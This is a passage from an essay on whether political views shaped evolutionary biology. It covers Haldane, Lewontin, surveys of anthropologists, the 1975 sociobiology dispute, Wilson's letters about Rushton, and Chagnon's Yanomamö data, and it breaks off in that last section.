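J. B. S. Haldane, a founder of mathematical genetics, joined the British Communist Party in 1942 and wrote regularly for its newspaper. Ten years earlier he had calculated that a gene for altruism could spread in small groups, but he doubted that many such genes were common in humans. He is better known for joking that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins. The joke uses the reasoning of kin selection. Brothers share half their genes and cousins an eighth, so in both cases the genes saved balance the genes lost.

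In *Gender and Politics Among Anthropologists in the Units of Selection Debate* (2014), Yaworsky, Horowitz and Kickham wonder whether Haldane wanted to show that selection could produce genuine altruism because the result suited his politics. They also cite the biologist Lee Dugatkin, who thought Haldane was good at keeping his politics out of his work on evolution. Haldane's politics had a more visible effect on his response to Trofim Lysenko, the Soviet agronomist who rejected genetics with Stalin's support. Haldane was slow to condemn him in public.

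John Maynard Smith, Haldane's student, was also a Communist. He left the party in 1956, after Soviet troops crushed the uprising in Hungary, and published his haystack model against Wynne-Edwards eight years later. He is therefore a less clear exception than people often suggest, though leaving the party did not make him a conservative. Piel (2019), in *John Maynard Smith and the Fact(s) of Evolution*, says he wanted science to be responsible to society and believed that it advances by constant critical testing. He defended the orthodox view in some disputes and attacked it in others.

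Robert Trivers is a clearer exception. In the early 1970s he explained help between unrelated animals as an exchange of favours, and argued that even parents and their young have conflicting interests. A chick is fully related to itself but only half related to its siblings, so selection favours chicks that demand more food than it benefits the parent to give. Critics of sociobiology often saw such theories as right-wing. Trivers was a close friend of Huey Newton, co-founder of the Black Panther Party, and joined the party himself in 1979. He joined after publishing the theories, so his membership cannot have influenced them, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they expressed conservative politics.

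### Lewontin's mice

Richard Lewontin was a Marxist who, according to The Yale Review's *Hard Wired*, worked closely with the radical group Science for the People. He also produced the best early evidence for group selection, from a set of genetic variants in house mice called t-alleles.

A male mouse normally passes a given copy of a gene to half his young. A male with one t-allele passes it to about 90% of them. The allele would take over completely if two copies did not do so much harm. Some versions kill any embryo that has two copies, and others leave males with two copies sterile. For a lethal version, we can calculate where the two effects balance in a large, freely mixing population. If a carrier male passes the allele to a share *m* of his young, the proportion of adults that carry it settles at:

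1 − √[(1 − *m*) / *m*]

When *m* is 0.9, this comes to two-thirds. Lewontin and the geneticist L. C. Dunn found that wild mice carried t-alleles considerably less often than such calculations predicted. Lewontin proposed that this was because mice breed in small groups. Where the allele makes males with two copies sterile, a group can by chance end up with only such males. The group then dies out, and its t-alleles are lost. Later researchers found that other causes also contribute, such as carriers' sperm performing poorly when a female mates with several males.

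Lewontin fits the common belief, since he was a left-wing biologist who supported group selection. But his claim about the t-alleles involved no kindness or cooperation, only a harmful gene that spreads within groups and sometimes destroys them. He based it on breeding ratios and counts of wild mice. This evidence persuaded the leading sceptic, George Williams, who accepted the claim in 1966 although he rejected nearly every other claim of group selection.

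### Eleven scientists

The table also includes two scientists from the political right, Ronald Fisher and Konrad Lorenz. Fisher was a conservative and a eugenicist. Lorenz, an Austrian zoologist, joined the Nazi Party in 1938 and later argued that animals hold back in fights because this benefits their species.

| Scientist | Declared politics | Scientific position | Fits the common belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
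| Kropotkin | Anarchist | Mutual aid is a main factor of evolution | Yes |
| Allee | Quaker pacifist | Animals benefit widely from living together | Yes |
| Emerson | Hoped for a more cooperative society | Insect colonies evolve as units | Yes |
| Fisher | Conservative, eugenicist | Selection acts mainly on individuals | Yes |
| Huxley | Moderate liberal | Nature is a struggle that society should restrain | Partly |
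| Lewontin | Marxist | Selection can act on genes, individuals and groups | Partly |
| Simpson | Liberal opponent of totalitarianism | Selection acts on individuals | Unclear |
| Haldane | Communist | Altruism spreads mainly among relatives | No |
| Maynard Smith | Communist until 1956 | Group selection is usually too weak to matter | No |
| Trivers | Black Panther from 1979 | Even families have conflicting interests | No |
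| Lorenz | Nazi Party member from 1938 | Animals behave for the good of the species | No |

Four of the eleven scientists in the table fit the prediction, four do not, and three depend on interpretation. The count could easily change with different choices of evidence or date. Haldane would fit if the table cited his model of altruism in small groups instead of his joke about cousins. Williams and E. O. Wilson both became more favourable to group selection late in their careers, so their entries would depend on the year chosen.

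The choice of which scientists to include matters even more. Historians notice a scientist's politics when it makes a good story, as with an anarchist who finds cooperation in nature. Suppose 200 biologists' politics and scientific positions were unrelated, and 100 of them matched the common belief by chance. If historians wrote about 40 of those who matched and 10 of those who didn't, 80% of the biologists in their books would fit the belief. Someone trying to refute the belief can produce the opposite result by collecting exceptions, as defenders of sociobiology have often done with Maynard Smith and Trivers. A fair list would require choosing the names before looking up their politics, for instance by taking everyone who published on group selection between 1962 and 1975.

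### Whether evolutionary researchers are conservative

Surveys come closer to a fair sample, because the researcher decides whom to ask without knowing their politics. Some tested the charge that people who apply evolution to human behaviour have a right-wing agenda. In 2007 Joshua Tybur, Geoffrey Miller and Steven Gangestad published an online survey of 168 American doctoral students in psychology. Thirty-one called themselves adaptationists, meaning they explained the mind largely as a product of natural selection. They were much less conservative than the American public and no more conservative than the other 137 students, though with only 31 adaptationists, the survey could have missed a modest difference.

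Lyle and Smith (2012), in *How Conservative Are Evolutionary Anthropologists?*, asked anthropology students similar questions just before the 2008 presidential election. About a quarter of those invited took part. Of the 271 in the final sample, 86 described their approach as evolutionary, and 88% of these supported Barack Obama, compared with 65% of Americans with a postgraduate degree. Only 2.4% were Republicans, compared with 28% of the public.

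The evolutionary students differed significantly from other anthropology students on only three of 15 political questions. They were more supportive of separating church and state, but a little less opposed to privatising social security and less enthusiastic about a higher minimum wage. Their support for raising the minimum wage averaged 1.42 on a scale from −3 to +3, compared with 2.04 for the other students. Men made up 65% of the evolutionary group and 45% of the rest, which may explain part of the gap, since American men tend to be less left-wing than women.

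These two surveys are strong evidence against the claim that the field attracted conservatives, at least among American students in the 2000s. They are weaker evidence about the founders of sociobiology in 1975, and they do not resolve critics' worries about how other people will use the research. Lyle and Smith acknowledge this. They quote a 1998 foreword in which Lewontin and the ecologist Richard Levins wrote of the struggle between biological and cultural explanations that "the real issues are political", a view that makes a researcher's vote irrelevant.

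### Politics and opinion within a field

Researchers have also surveyed people in the same profession to see whether they disagree along political lines. Yaworsky and colleagues emailed 681 evolutionary anthropologists at American graduate schools and received 175 usable replies. They wanted to test two conflicting suspicions about group selection. Hamilton thought it appealed to progressives, while Coyne and Pinker had linked it to conservative values.

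Most of the anthropologists were receptive to group selection, although far more of them had learned from mentors who favoured kin selection. About 79% thought that selection between cultural groups had been important in human evolution, and 55% thought that selection at several levels explained human social life better than kin selection. The article's text reports that 80% rejected Pinker's claim that group selection is useless to social science, but its results table gives 65%. ProSocial World's *The tide of opinion on group selection has turned* welcomed the findings, but only 26% of those contacted had replied, and people with an interest in group selection may have been more likely to reply.

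As Hamilton had expected, liberals were more likely than conservatives to prefer selection at several levels as an explanation of human social life. They were also less likely to believe that tribal conflict had been a main force in human evolution. The combination is odd because war between tribes is the mechanism theorists most often propose for group selection in humans. One respondent was baffled that people regard both group selection and a peaceful prehistory as left-wing ideas. The liberals may have had gentler mechanisms in mind, such as shared child care, or they may have been drawn to each idea separately because it sounded humane.

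Anthropologists whose mentors strongly favoured kin selection were more likely to emphasise tribal conflict, and this effect was about as large as the effect of being a liberal. Gender, expertise, politics, mentors and years since the doctorate together explained only about 16% of the variation in answers about tribal conflict. Politics had no detectable connection with belief in genuine altruism or in the possibility of an equal society, although the common view implies that its connection with these beliefs should be the strongest.

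Horowitz, Yaworsky and Kickham (2019), in *Anthropology's Science Wars*, surveyed a wider range of anthropologists. They wrote to 1,553 professors in 2016 and received 301 usable replies (19%). Several questions were about Napoleon Chagnon, who had reported that among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, men who had killed had more children than other men.

| Share who agreed or found it plausible | Radicals | Liberals | Moderates |
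|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary biology helps to explain key aspects of human cultures | 31% | 62% | 55% |
| Tribal conflict was a principal selective force in human nature | 18% | 38% | 44% |
| Men have evolved a desire for more sexual variety than women | 9% | 33% | 36% |
| Chagnon's research on violence and reproduction is credible | 15% | 39% | 55% |
| Ideology led Chagnon to present a warlike view of human nature | 82% | 45% | 28% |

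The anthropologists' politics correlated with their opinion of Chagnon's motives as well as their view of his findings. None of the radicals disagreed that he was ideologically motivated. An accusation of bias can therefore depend on the accuser's politics as much as a scientific opinion can, and many accusers from one political camp provide little more evidence than a few do.

Training mattered as well. Among biological anthropologists, 64% found Chagnon's research credible, compared with 26% of cultural anthropologists, a gap about as wide as that between moderates and radicals. When Horowitz and colleagues accounted for training and gender, radicals still differed significantly from conservatives and libertarians on 20 of 38 questions. But those comparisons rely on only two conservatives and three libertarians. The team also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for a difference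 in the expected direction to count as significant. The gaps between radicals and liberals are better evidence because they come from 37 radicals and 213 liberals.

Surveys of other professions have found similar divisions. The College Fix's *Study looks at groupthink among sociologists through their underlying emotions* reports that political orientation was the strongest predictor of how sociologists responded to 31 statements about their field. In Scientific American's *Are Social Scientists Any Less Biased Than the Rest of Us?*, researchers who surveyed economists report that 81% of liberal economists said corporations use political influence to hold back alternative energy, compared with 27% of libertarian ones. Whether corporations do this is a question of fact, so many economists in at least one group must be wrong, but the survey does not show which group.

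Evolutionary scholars have also reported feeling political pressure. According to PsyPost's *Evolutionary scholars worry political trends are impeding progress in evolutionary psychology*, respondents to a 2020 survey were less optimistic than those in 2010 and reported growing hostility to evolutionary models. They attributed this hostility both to the models' real implications and to a mistaken belief that such models are inherently racist or sexist. The 2020 sample contained more professors and fewer students, so age may explain some of the drop in optimism. The survey also covered only evolutionary scholars' impressions of their critics.

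### Political slant and replication

If researchers let weak studies through because they like the conclusions, those studies should fail more often when someone repeats them. Reinero and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is the Political Slant of Psychology Research Related to Scientific Replicability?*, an adversarial collaboration, which is a study designed jointly by people who disagree. They used 194 psychology articles whose findings other researchers had tried to replicate, in attempts with more than 1.3 million participants. Six doctoral students and 511 adults recruited online judged how liberal or conservative the articles' conclusions were, according to PsyPost's *Political slant of psychological research does not appear to affect study replicability*.

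Liberal findings replicated about as often as conservative ones, regardless of the politics of the person who judged them. Reinero and colleagues found modest evidence, however, that strongly slanted work of either kind was less reliable. The strength of the original statistics predicted replication much more consistently.

This is good evidence against the idea that psychologists publish flimsy results whenever these favour the left. Reinero and Van Bavel, in *Researchers' Politics Don't Undermine Their Scientific Results*, concluded that psychology should worry more about research practices than about researchers' politics. Their title overstates what the study showed, because it measured the slant of published findings, not the politics of the researchers. Replication also cannot detect some of the ways politics can affect research. If psychologists never run a study because they fear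 the answer, or leave an unwelcome result unpublished, nobody can try to replicate it. Researchers can also draw a conclusion that their data do not support, even if the experiment replicates perfectly.

### What a correlation shows about distortion

We should expect some correlation between politics and scientific opinion even among honest researchers. Students with different politics choose different subfields, learn from different mentors and read different books. Some change their politics because of what they learn. A correlation may therefore be only slightly more likely if distortion is common than if it is rare, which would make it weak evidence of distortion. Researchers could learn more by recording students' politics before training and their scientific views some years later. That would rule out the possibility that the science had shaped their politics, but not that they had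 begun with different and reasonable expectations.

The lack of a correlation can also mislead. Jussim (2023) cites a report that more than 90% of social psychologists identify as liberal. If everyone in a field shared the same politics and undervalued a study with an unwelcome conclusion, like the reader who ended at 33% instead of 60% after the study of birds feeding their neighbours, a survey would still find no link between politics and opinion, because neither would vary within the field.

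## Archives and interviews: the sociobiology dispute

Surveys record only the politics people are willing to state to a stranger. The evidence on sociobiology goes further because it includes interviews and letters. *Politics by Scientific Means and Science by Political Means* (Ullica Segerstråle, 2000) draws on interviews with participants, including one with Wilson in 1981, at the height of the controversy. Wilson later gave his letters to the Library of Congress, and in 2022 two pairs of researchers published what they had found there.

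### The book and its last chapter

In the 25 middle chapters of *Sociobiology: The New Synthesis* (1975), Wilson brought together the new theories of altruism by Hamilton, Trivers and others and applied them across the animal kingdom. Biologists admired these chapters. By Wilson's account, the Animal Behavior Society in 1989 rated the book the most important ever written on animal behaviour, just ahead of one by Darwin.

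In the last chapter, Wilson suggested that natural selection had also shaped human sex roles, aggression, morality and religion. He wrote that people are "absurdly easy to indoctrinate" and speculated about "conformer genes". He also thought genes might influence some behavioural differences between cultures. Most social scientists at the time explained human behaviour by learning and culture. In 1969, the psychologist Arthur Jensen had caused an uproar by suggesting that genes could explain the gap between black and white Americans' average IQ scores. According to Segerstråle, Wilson was extremely careful about IQ and race in the book.

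The *New York Times* announced the book on its front page on 28 May 1975, and its reporter predicted that the chapter on humans would cause controversy. The article may have helped cause that controversy, because critics in the Boston area responded to it by forming what became known as the Sociobiology Study Group.

### The letter and Wilson's reply

In November 1975, Allen, Beckwith and colleagues objected to sociobiology on both political and scientific grounds in *Against "Sociobiology"*, a letter to the *New York Review of Books*. The sixteen signers included a schoolteacher, doctors and several students, as well as Gould and Lewontin.

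"Against 'Sociobiology'" made the political argument that theories of an inherited human nature keep returning, however often scientists refute them, because they justify the privileges of a class, race or sex. It said such theories had been an important basis for American sterilisation and immigration laws, and for the eugenics policies that led to the Nazi gas chambers. It called Wilson's book the latest attempt to revive them, and claimed that the book's scientific approach "conceals political assumptions".

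The history is largely right, since eugenicists did cite heredity to support those laws. The signers' claim that people would use Wilson's book in the same way was a prediction. They had much less evidence that prejudice had shaped the book, and relied mainly on the resemblance between the human nature Wilson described and the society he lived in.

Wilson replied in The New York Review of Books in December. He called the passage about gas chambers an "ugly, irresponsible, and totally false accusation" and complained that he had learned of the letter only three days before it appeared, although two of the signers worked in his building. Most of his reply concerned misquotation. The signers had accused him, for example, of making human slavery seem natural by finding it throughout the animal kingdom. He answered that he had reported slavery in his book only in ants and humans, and that in June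 he had written that ant slavery probably holds no lesson for us.

Wilson also denied that he treated whatever exists as good. In a magazine article a month before the letter, he had warned against this error, which philosophers call the naturalistic fallacy, and wrote that a tendency to make war might well be in our genes and could now "lead to global suicide". The signers contradicted themselves by summing up his view as "what is adaptive is good, therefore what exists is good" and complaining in the same paragraph that he had called our hostility to outsiders crude and primitive.

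Wilson was also careless with his critics' words. Wilson (1976) reported that they believed social behaviour to be entirely learned. He attributed this belief to their politics, arguing that people who want to build any society they choose need human nature to be infinitely malleable. But the signers had written that they did not deny "genetic components to human behavior". They had said only that they suspected human universals lay more in eating, excreting and sleeping than in habits such as warfare.

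The critics soon gave a more defensible account of their political objection. Allen, Beckwith and colleagues (1976) wrote in *Sociobiology* that the issue was how such theories legitimise existing institutions, whatever their creators' motives. Lewontin, one of the best-known signers of the November letter, had taken a similar position within three weeks of it. In Skeptic (2022), Bert Hölldobler, an ant specialist who wrote several books with Wilson, quotes Lewontin's December 1975 interview with the *Harvard Crimson*. Lewontin said that any genetic determinism can feed racist beliefs but that sociobiology "is not a racist doctrine", a view that readers of the letter would hardly have guessed he held.

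### The protests

Some opponents tried to stop Wilson from speaking. Montgomery, in *Edward O. Wilson*, remembers an October 1976 lecture in a hall that seated about 800. Protesters in the balcony began shouting moments after Wilson started, and the organisers called off the talk.

In February 1978 Wilson, with a broken leg in plaster, went to Washington to speak at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Before his lecture, about ten members of the International Committee Against Racism chanted "Racist Wilson, you can't hide, we charge you with genocide!" and poured a pitcher of iced water over him. Sastre, in *Sociobiology on Trial*, recounts that Wilson dried himself with paper towels, gave the lecture and received a standing ovation. Gould publicly condemned the protest. The protesters belonged to a different organisation from the Sociobiology Study Group.

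The campaign may also have weakened scientific criticism of the book. Sastre, who strongly favours Wilson, reports that the Harvard biologist Ernst Mayr disagreed with Wilson on scientific grounds and thought solid objections would have been easy to raise. According to Sastre, however, several scholars withdrew their reviews of the book because they feared helping the campaign.

### The critics' scientific case

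Nobody had found any of the genes for human behaviour that Wilson discussed. To show that conformity evolved by natural selection, a researcher would need evidence that people differ in how much they conform, that they inherit part of the difference, and that conformists once left more children. Wilson started from the fact that people conform, but they would also conform if every child simply learned to, so this fact barely supports the genetic explanation over the cultural one.

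Wilson's defenders answered that evolutionary theorists always work with hypothetical genes. Hamilton knew of no actual gene for altruism when he worked out his rule. Segerstråle found that this disagreement was fundamental. Many of the critics came from laboratory science, where researchers do not talk about a gene until they can identify it, while the modellers expected later research to fill in the details. Both practices are reasonable, but although a hypothetical gene lets a theorist calculate what would happen if a behaviour were inherited, it provides no evidence that the behaviour is inherited.

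The critics also complained that Wilson's explanations could fit anything. He could explain obedience to leaders by saying that it was useful to our ancestors, and rebellion by saying that moral codes from the days of hunting and gathering no longer suit modern life. His theory predicted neither behavior because it could so easily explain both.

Gould and Lewontin turned this complaint into a general criticism of evolutionary biology in "The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm" (1979). Resting a dome on arches leaves curved triangular spaces between the arches as a by-product. In the basilica of San Marco in Venice, mosaics fill these spaces so well that a visitor might think the architect had planned the building around them. Gould and Lewontin argued that many features of organisms are also by-products, and that biologists who invent a use for each one resemble Dr Pangloss,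 the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that everything is for the best. Blood, for example, is red because the molecule that carries oxygen happens to be red, so biologists don't need to explain how redness helped our ancestors.

Richard Dawkins thought the comparison with Pangloss unfair, because biologists who assume that a feature is useful do so only to find out what it does. Maynard Smith similarly said that the aim was to test particular hypotheses, not to prove that nature is perfect. Some biologists did work this way. For example, researchers tested Lack's theory of clutch size by adding chicks to nests, and the results could have contradicted it. Wilson's last chapter offered few tests of this kind, so the criticism applies much better to it than to the best work on animals.

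Another objection was that societies can change completely within a few generations, which is too fast for natural selection. In the simplest model, if carriers of a gene variant leave 5% more children than other people, the odds of finding the variant in a random person grow by 5% per generation. For the variant to spread from 10% of people to 90%, the odds must rise from 1:9 to 9:1, an 81-fold increase that takes about 90 generations, or more than 2,000 years.

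Wilson had anticipated the problem and proposed a "multiplier effect", by which a small genetic change could produce a large social one. The critics said he gave no evidence for it. In 1981 he and the physicist Charles Lumsden published a mathematical theory that included a "thousand-year rule", the claim that genes and culture can change substantially together in about a thousand years. In the model above, a gene would spread from 10% to 90% in that time only if its carriers left about 12% more children in every generation. Maynard Smith and a colleague found, in a review quoted in *More accusations that E. O. Wilson was a racist* (Why Evolution Is True, 2022), that the rule followed directly from "the assumption of high heritability and strong selection". Their verdict carries particular weight because, unlike Lewontin, who called the model absurd, they were sympathetic to Wilson's project.

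The critics also had a good point that using words such as "slavery" and "caste" for insects, as Wilson did, can suggest that the human institutions have the same origin, even if the writer denies it. They objected that he relied on a speculative picture of prehistory, in which men hunted large animals while women gathered plants and looked after children.

### Which objections lasted

Wilson eventually accepted part of the criticism. Lerdau (2022), in *The complicated legacy of E. O. Wilson*, concludes that he first embraced, then popularised and finally rejected an extreme hereditarian view of human nature. Geneticists have since found that most differences in human behaviour involve a great many gene variants, each with a tiny effect, so a single gene for spite or conformity is unlikely. But they have also found that differences in personality and many other traits are partly genetic,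 so inheritance matters to much more than eating, excreting and sleeping.

The objection about culture lasted too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three fields that continue Wilson's project for humans: human behavioural ecology, evolutionary psychology and dual inheritance theory. Dual inheritance theorists treat culture as a second system of inheritance alongside genes, which is close to the view that critics had accused Wilson of neglecting. Researchers in all three fields still look mainly for adaptations, so the spandrels paper did not persuade them to give up that method. Wilson had hoped that his project would take over the social sciences, but Dennis (2018), in *The strange survival and apparent resurgence of sociobiology*, finds that sociobiology remains marginal there.

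### What Segerstråle learned from the participants

Segerstråle argued that Wilson and Lewontin each combined a moral aim with a view of good science. Wilson grew up Southern Baptist and later lost his faith. He wanted biology to provide an alternative to religious morality, and wrote of "a genetically accurate and therefore completely fair code of ethics". He also hoped that knowledge of human nature would help people avoid destroying themselves and the rest of life on earth. These aims suited his scientific style of making bold syntheses and leaving the details for later.

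Lewontin trusted careful experiments on real genes and thought Wilson's ambitions were not serious science. He also believed that powerful people would use weak theories of human nature to excuse the harm their institutions did. Segerstråle called scientists like him "weeders", because they felt a duty to root out bad science even in fields far from their own. Most scientists are "planters", who try to produce new knowledge and expect others to correct mistakes in the normal course of research. A planter whose work was ordinary by its field's standards could therefore be astonished when a weeder called it dangerous.

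Wilson's critics read his book for a hidden political intention, and thought he had placed 500 pages on animals between two chapters on humans to disguise a defence of social inequality. Researchers on animal behaviour tended to regard the human chapters as a distraction from the more interesting material on animals. When Wilson criticised established religion in *On Human Nature* (1978), his opponents took even this as support for conservative politics.

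Wilson's critics were right that he had a purpose beyond describing animals, but they seem to have misidentified it. He told Segerstråle that he had mainly wanted to provoke social scientists into taking biology seriously. His word alone is weak evidence, because people accused of political bias have an obvious reason to give an innocent explanation. His published attacks on religion are better evidence, because someone who mainly wanted to defend the existing order would have had little reason to make them.

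Wilson likewise explained his opponents' views by their politics. He called them "tabula rasa Marxists", meaning that their politics required the mind to be a blank slate, and his friend Bernard Davis accused Gould of "Neo-Lysenkoism", after the Soviet agronomist Lysenko. Segerstråle thought that each side was so sure of its own science that it could explain the other's conclusions only by ideology. If so, both sides would have made these accusations almost as often even if they were false, so the accusations are very weak evidence that politics distorted the science.

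### Science by political means

People usually describe the dispute as one in which one side or both used biology to advance a political cause. Segerstråle proposed that it was also "science by political means", in which politics served a scientific argument. Gould and Lewontin wanted biologists to take non-adaptive explanations seriously, but most of their colleagues did not think the matter worth discussing. In her account, a political scandal would make those colleagues pay attention, and Gould and Lewontin could then present the scientific argument by itself.

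Segerstråle's best evidence is a comment Gould made at a 1984 meeting of the radical group Science for the People. "We opened up the debate by taking a strong position," he said, explaining that scientists keep quiet until expressing contrary opinions has some legitimacy. Lewontin remarked at the same meeting that the uproar had been good for evolutionary biology. Sastre's anniversary article, which Iona Italia translated from French, has Gould opening the debate "from a position of strength". This makes the remark sound more calculating than it does in Segerstråle's version.

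Gould was speaking nine years after the letter, and people often describe a useful result as if they had planned it. His comment is consistent with a deliberate strategy, but also with sincere outrage that later helped his scientific cause. Segerstråle believed that both men genuinely shared the group's anger. Gould's scientific interest predated 1975. He and Niles Eldredge published their theory that species change in short bursts in 1972, and it was an early part of his challenge to conventional views of evolution.

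Some biologists Segerstråle interviewed similarly suspected that Wilson had added the chapter on humans "to make a splash". But he had less need of a scandal, because a large, well-reviewed book on animal behaviour would probably have sold well without one.

### Lewontin's and Levins's Marxism

Lewontin was open about his politics. In an essay on Lysenko, reprinted in *The Dialectical Biologist* (1985), he and the ecologist Richard Levins wrote that they had tried with some success to guide their research by Marxist philosophy. In *Not in Our Genes* (1984), as quoted by the blog Darwinian Conservatism (2026), Lewontin, Steven Rose and Leon Kamin declared their commitment to "a more socially just—a socialist—society".

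This philosophy influenced the questions Lewontin asked. Marxists of his kind emphasise that things shape each other, and he argued that organisms change their environments as well as adapting to them. Beavers, for instance, live in ponds that they made. Biologists now study such effects under the name "niche construction", and they don't need to be Marxists to do so. As a source of hypotheses, Lewontin's politics did not harm science and may have helped it.

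The connection between his politics and the standard of evidence he set is more worrying. Ten days before the letter appeared, Lewontin told the *Harvard Gazette* that scientists knew so little, and had such weak methods, that he could not imagine their finding lasting truths about human nature. He said any research on the genetic control of human behaviour was "bound to produce a pseudo-science that will inevitably be misused", because the powerful wanted excuses. Lewontin was dismissing studies that nobody had yet done, and no result could have met his standard. He did limit the claim to the methods then available, which were poor.

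Hölldobler tells a more damaging story. At a debate in Boston in 1976, Lewontin said there was not a shred of evidence that babies' basic facial expressions are innate. When Hölldobler began to list the evidence, Lewontin backed down at once. Hölldobler says Lewontin came to his office the next day. When Hölldobler asked why he distorted Wilson's writings, Lewontin answered that this was a political battle and "All means are justified to win this battle". If Lewontin said this, he came close to admitting distortion. But Hölldobler was Wilson's friend, and he published the conversation 46 years later, after Lewontin's death. The story deserves some weight, though much less than the *Gazette* interview.

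### Wilson's letters to Rushton

J. Philippe Rushton was a psychologist at the University of Western Ontario who claimed that black people are, on average, genetically less intelligent than white people. Farina and Gibbons (2022), in *The Last Refuge of Scoundrels*, describe how they came across four folders with Rushton's name on them while exploring Wilson's papers out of a general interest in the sociobiology debate. The historians Mark Borrello and David Sepkoski found the correspondence independently, and wrote about it in The New York Review of Books' *Ideology as Biology* (2022). The letters show that Wilson helped Rushton repeatedly:

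| Date | What Wilson did |
|---|---|
| 1986 | Sponsored a paper by Rushton on altruism and the choice of mates in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* |
| September 1987 | Declined to sponsor a paper on race there, but offered to referee it for another sponsor |
| Some months later | Recommended the paper on race to *Ethology and Sociobiology*, which rejected it |
| November 1989 | Asked the National Association of Scholars, a conservative group, to support Rushton |
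| April 1990 | Told Rushton's university that his data and interpretation were sound |
| July 1990 | Warned one of Rushton's colleagues that the university was close to violating academic freedom |

Wilson declined to sponsor the paper on race, explaining that sponsoring it "would be counterproductive for both of us". He recalled the attack on him in 1978 and said that Gould and Lewontin would use any excuse to call him a racist again.

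Wilson's referee report on Rushton's race paper is the most revealing document because it shows how he judged evidence. Wilson and the ecologist Robert MacArthur had helped develop a theory of why some species, such as many insects, produce many young and give them little care, while others, such as elephants, produce few and look after them well. Rushton applied the theory to human races, claiming that black people tended towards the first strategy and white people towards the second, and that this explained differences in IQ. Wilson called the paper "brilliant" and asked only for a small clarification of a figure.

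Another referee accepted the data but rejected Rushton's interpretation as a basic mistake. The theory of r-K selection explains differences between species whose populations are limited in different ways, and the referee wrote that Rushton "either fails to understand r-K selection or is willfully misinterpreting it". Wilson knew the theory as well as anyone, yet he did not mention the problem.

In his referee report, Wilson claimed that a leading journal would readily have accepted the paper if it had been about another species. He was accusing other scientists of judging the work by its conclusion. But he seems to have made the same error in the paper's favor, perhaps because he admired Rushton for defying a taboo. A single report cannot prove this, since referees miss mistakes for many reasons, including haste.

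### What the letters change

The biologist Greg Mayer defended Wilson in Why Evolution Is True, calling the evidence "small beer". Mayer suggested that Wilson sponsored the 1986 paper to help his collaborator Lumsden, one of its co-authors, and wrote to the university to protect academic freedom after his own experience of persecution. Mayer also pointed out that in 1953 Wilson had co-written a well-known attack on the idea of subspecies, the zoological equivalent of races.

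These explanations are reasonable for the sponsorship and some of the letters, but they do not explain the referee's report, which Mayer did not discuss. A person can defend a colleague's right to publish without calling the work brilliant. Hölldobler did discuss the report, and admitted it was "a serious misjudgment". He guessed that Wilson had not read Rushton's work closely and saw him mainly as a fellow victim. He was sure Wilson would now say he had been wrong. But Borrello and Sepkoski found no sign that Wilson ever disowned Rushton, and in a 2009 interview Wilson still complained that race was a taboo subject.

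Jerry Coyne, who runs Why Evolution Is True and was once Lewontin's student, had a more mixed view. The letters lowered his opinion of Wilson as a person, but he was unsure whether to call Wilson a racist and still thought Wilson's science was usually excellent.

The letters are good evidence that in the late 1980s Wilson was too lenient towards a claim about race. They are much weaker evidence of his motives in 1975, because he wrote them more than a decade after the book, and the attacks on him may have changed his views by then. Borrello and Sepkoski themselves thought that Wilson had "backed himself into a far-right corner" by refusing to accept criticism. The letters also do not affect the strength of the scientific objections to his last chapter.

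The archives show how little a scientist's declared politics may reveal. In 1981 Wilson wrote in *Nature* that the scientific study of social behaviour offers no justification for racism, and in the 2004 edition of *On Human Nature* he wrote that discrete human races do not exist. Lewontin openly called himself a Marxist. In 1990, a reader who knew only the two men's public statements would have been wary of Lewontin's politics but had no warning of Wilson's sympathy for Rushton. Readers who distrust only the scientists who declare their politics also give others a reason to keep quiet about theirs.

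Even the private letters contain no declaration of racist politics. Wilson told Rushton's university that racism means using racial differences to advocate discrimination, and by that definition he did not consider himself or Rushton a racist. Readers may dispute the definition, but they can more easily establish that he recommended a paper that misapplied his own theory, just by comparing the two referees' reports.

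### Fifty years later

Writers still disagreed about the book at its fiftieth anniversary. *How Stephen Jay Gould Fought the Science Culture Wars* (2025), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, conceded that Wilson's treatment of human evolution was far better grounded in evidence than earlier popular books by Lorenz and Robert Ardrey. It presented the dispute as one between leftists and liberals over science and American democracy, which is very different from the original charge that Wilson was defending the privileges of the powerful.

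Sear (2025), in *The Legacy of Wilson's Sociobiology for the Human Evolutionary Behavioral Sciences*, attributed much of the attention and criticism to Wilson's "bombastic style" and his speculations about human behaviour. If so, a more cautious last chapter might have drawn less criticism, although the front-page publicity would still have attracted some.

Sastre sided completely with Wilson and declared that later research had confirmed Wilson's intuitions. Sastre also accused the signatories of the 1975 letter of avoiding any discussion of methods or mechanisms. This is untrue, because they set out five numbered objections, including the missing genes and the unexplained multiplier effect. Half a century later, Sastre was still describing the critics' case as purely political, much as they had once described Wilson's case.

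In *Beyond Controversy?*, a historian's study of how *Sociobiology* was promoted and received, Stuhrmann (2026) finds it almost impossible to separate the book from the controversy. Stuhrmann observes that few people now call themselves sociobiologists, and that writers mostly use the word for a position they oppose.

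## Reanalysed data: Yanomamö killers and Morton's skulls

Both sides in the sociobiology dispute could dismiss an unwelcome conclusion by pointing to the politics of whoever had reached it. This is harder when a scientist has published the data behind a claim, because an opponent can recalculate the result or measure the same objects again, and anyone else can check the opponent's work.

Researchers have reanalysed both Napoleon Chagnon's data on killers among the Yanomamö and Samuel Morton's measurements of skulls. Chagnon's critics treated him as a sociobiologist. Morton's accuser, Stephen Jay Gould, was one of E. O. Wilson's best-known opponents.

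### Chagnon's figures

Napoleon Chagnon's *Life Histories, Blood Revenge, and Warfare in a Tribal Population* (1988) describes 12 Yanomamö villages in southern Venezuela with 1,394 inhabitants. A Yanomamö man who kills must perform a purification ritual, so his neighbours generally know that he has killed. Chagnon never saw a killing, but he compared several informants' accounts and found them remarkably consistent. Everyone who shoots an arrow into a victim must perform the ritual, and in one case 15 raiders had shot the same man. "Killer" therefore includes men who took part in a shared killing, and by this definition 44% of men aged 25 or over were killers.

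The 137 living killers had on average 1.63 wives and 4.91 children. The 243 other men had 0.63 wives and 1.59 children. (The second figure for children should be 1.56, since these men had 380 children between them, but the slip is too small to matter.) Chagnon also divided the men by estimated age:

| Estimated age | Killers | Children per killer | Other men | Children per other man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
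| 20–24 | 5 | 1.00 | 78 | 0.18 |
| 25–30 | 14 | 1.57 | 58 | 0.86 |
| 31–40 | 43 | 2.83 | 61 | 2.02 |
| Over 41 | 75 | 6.99 | 46 | 4.19 |

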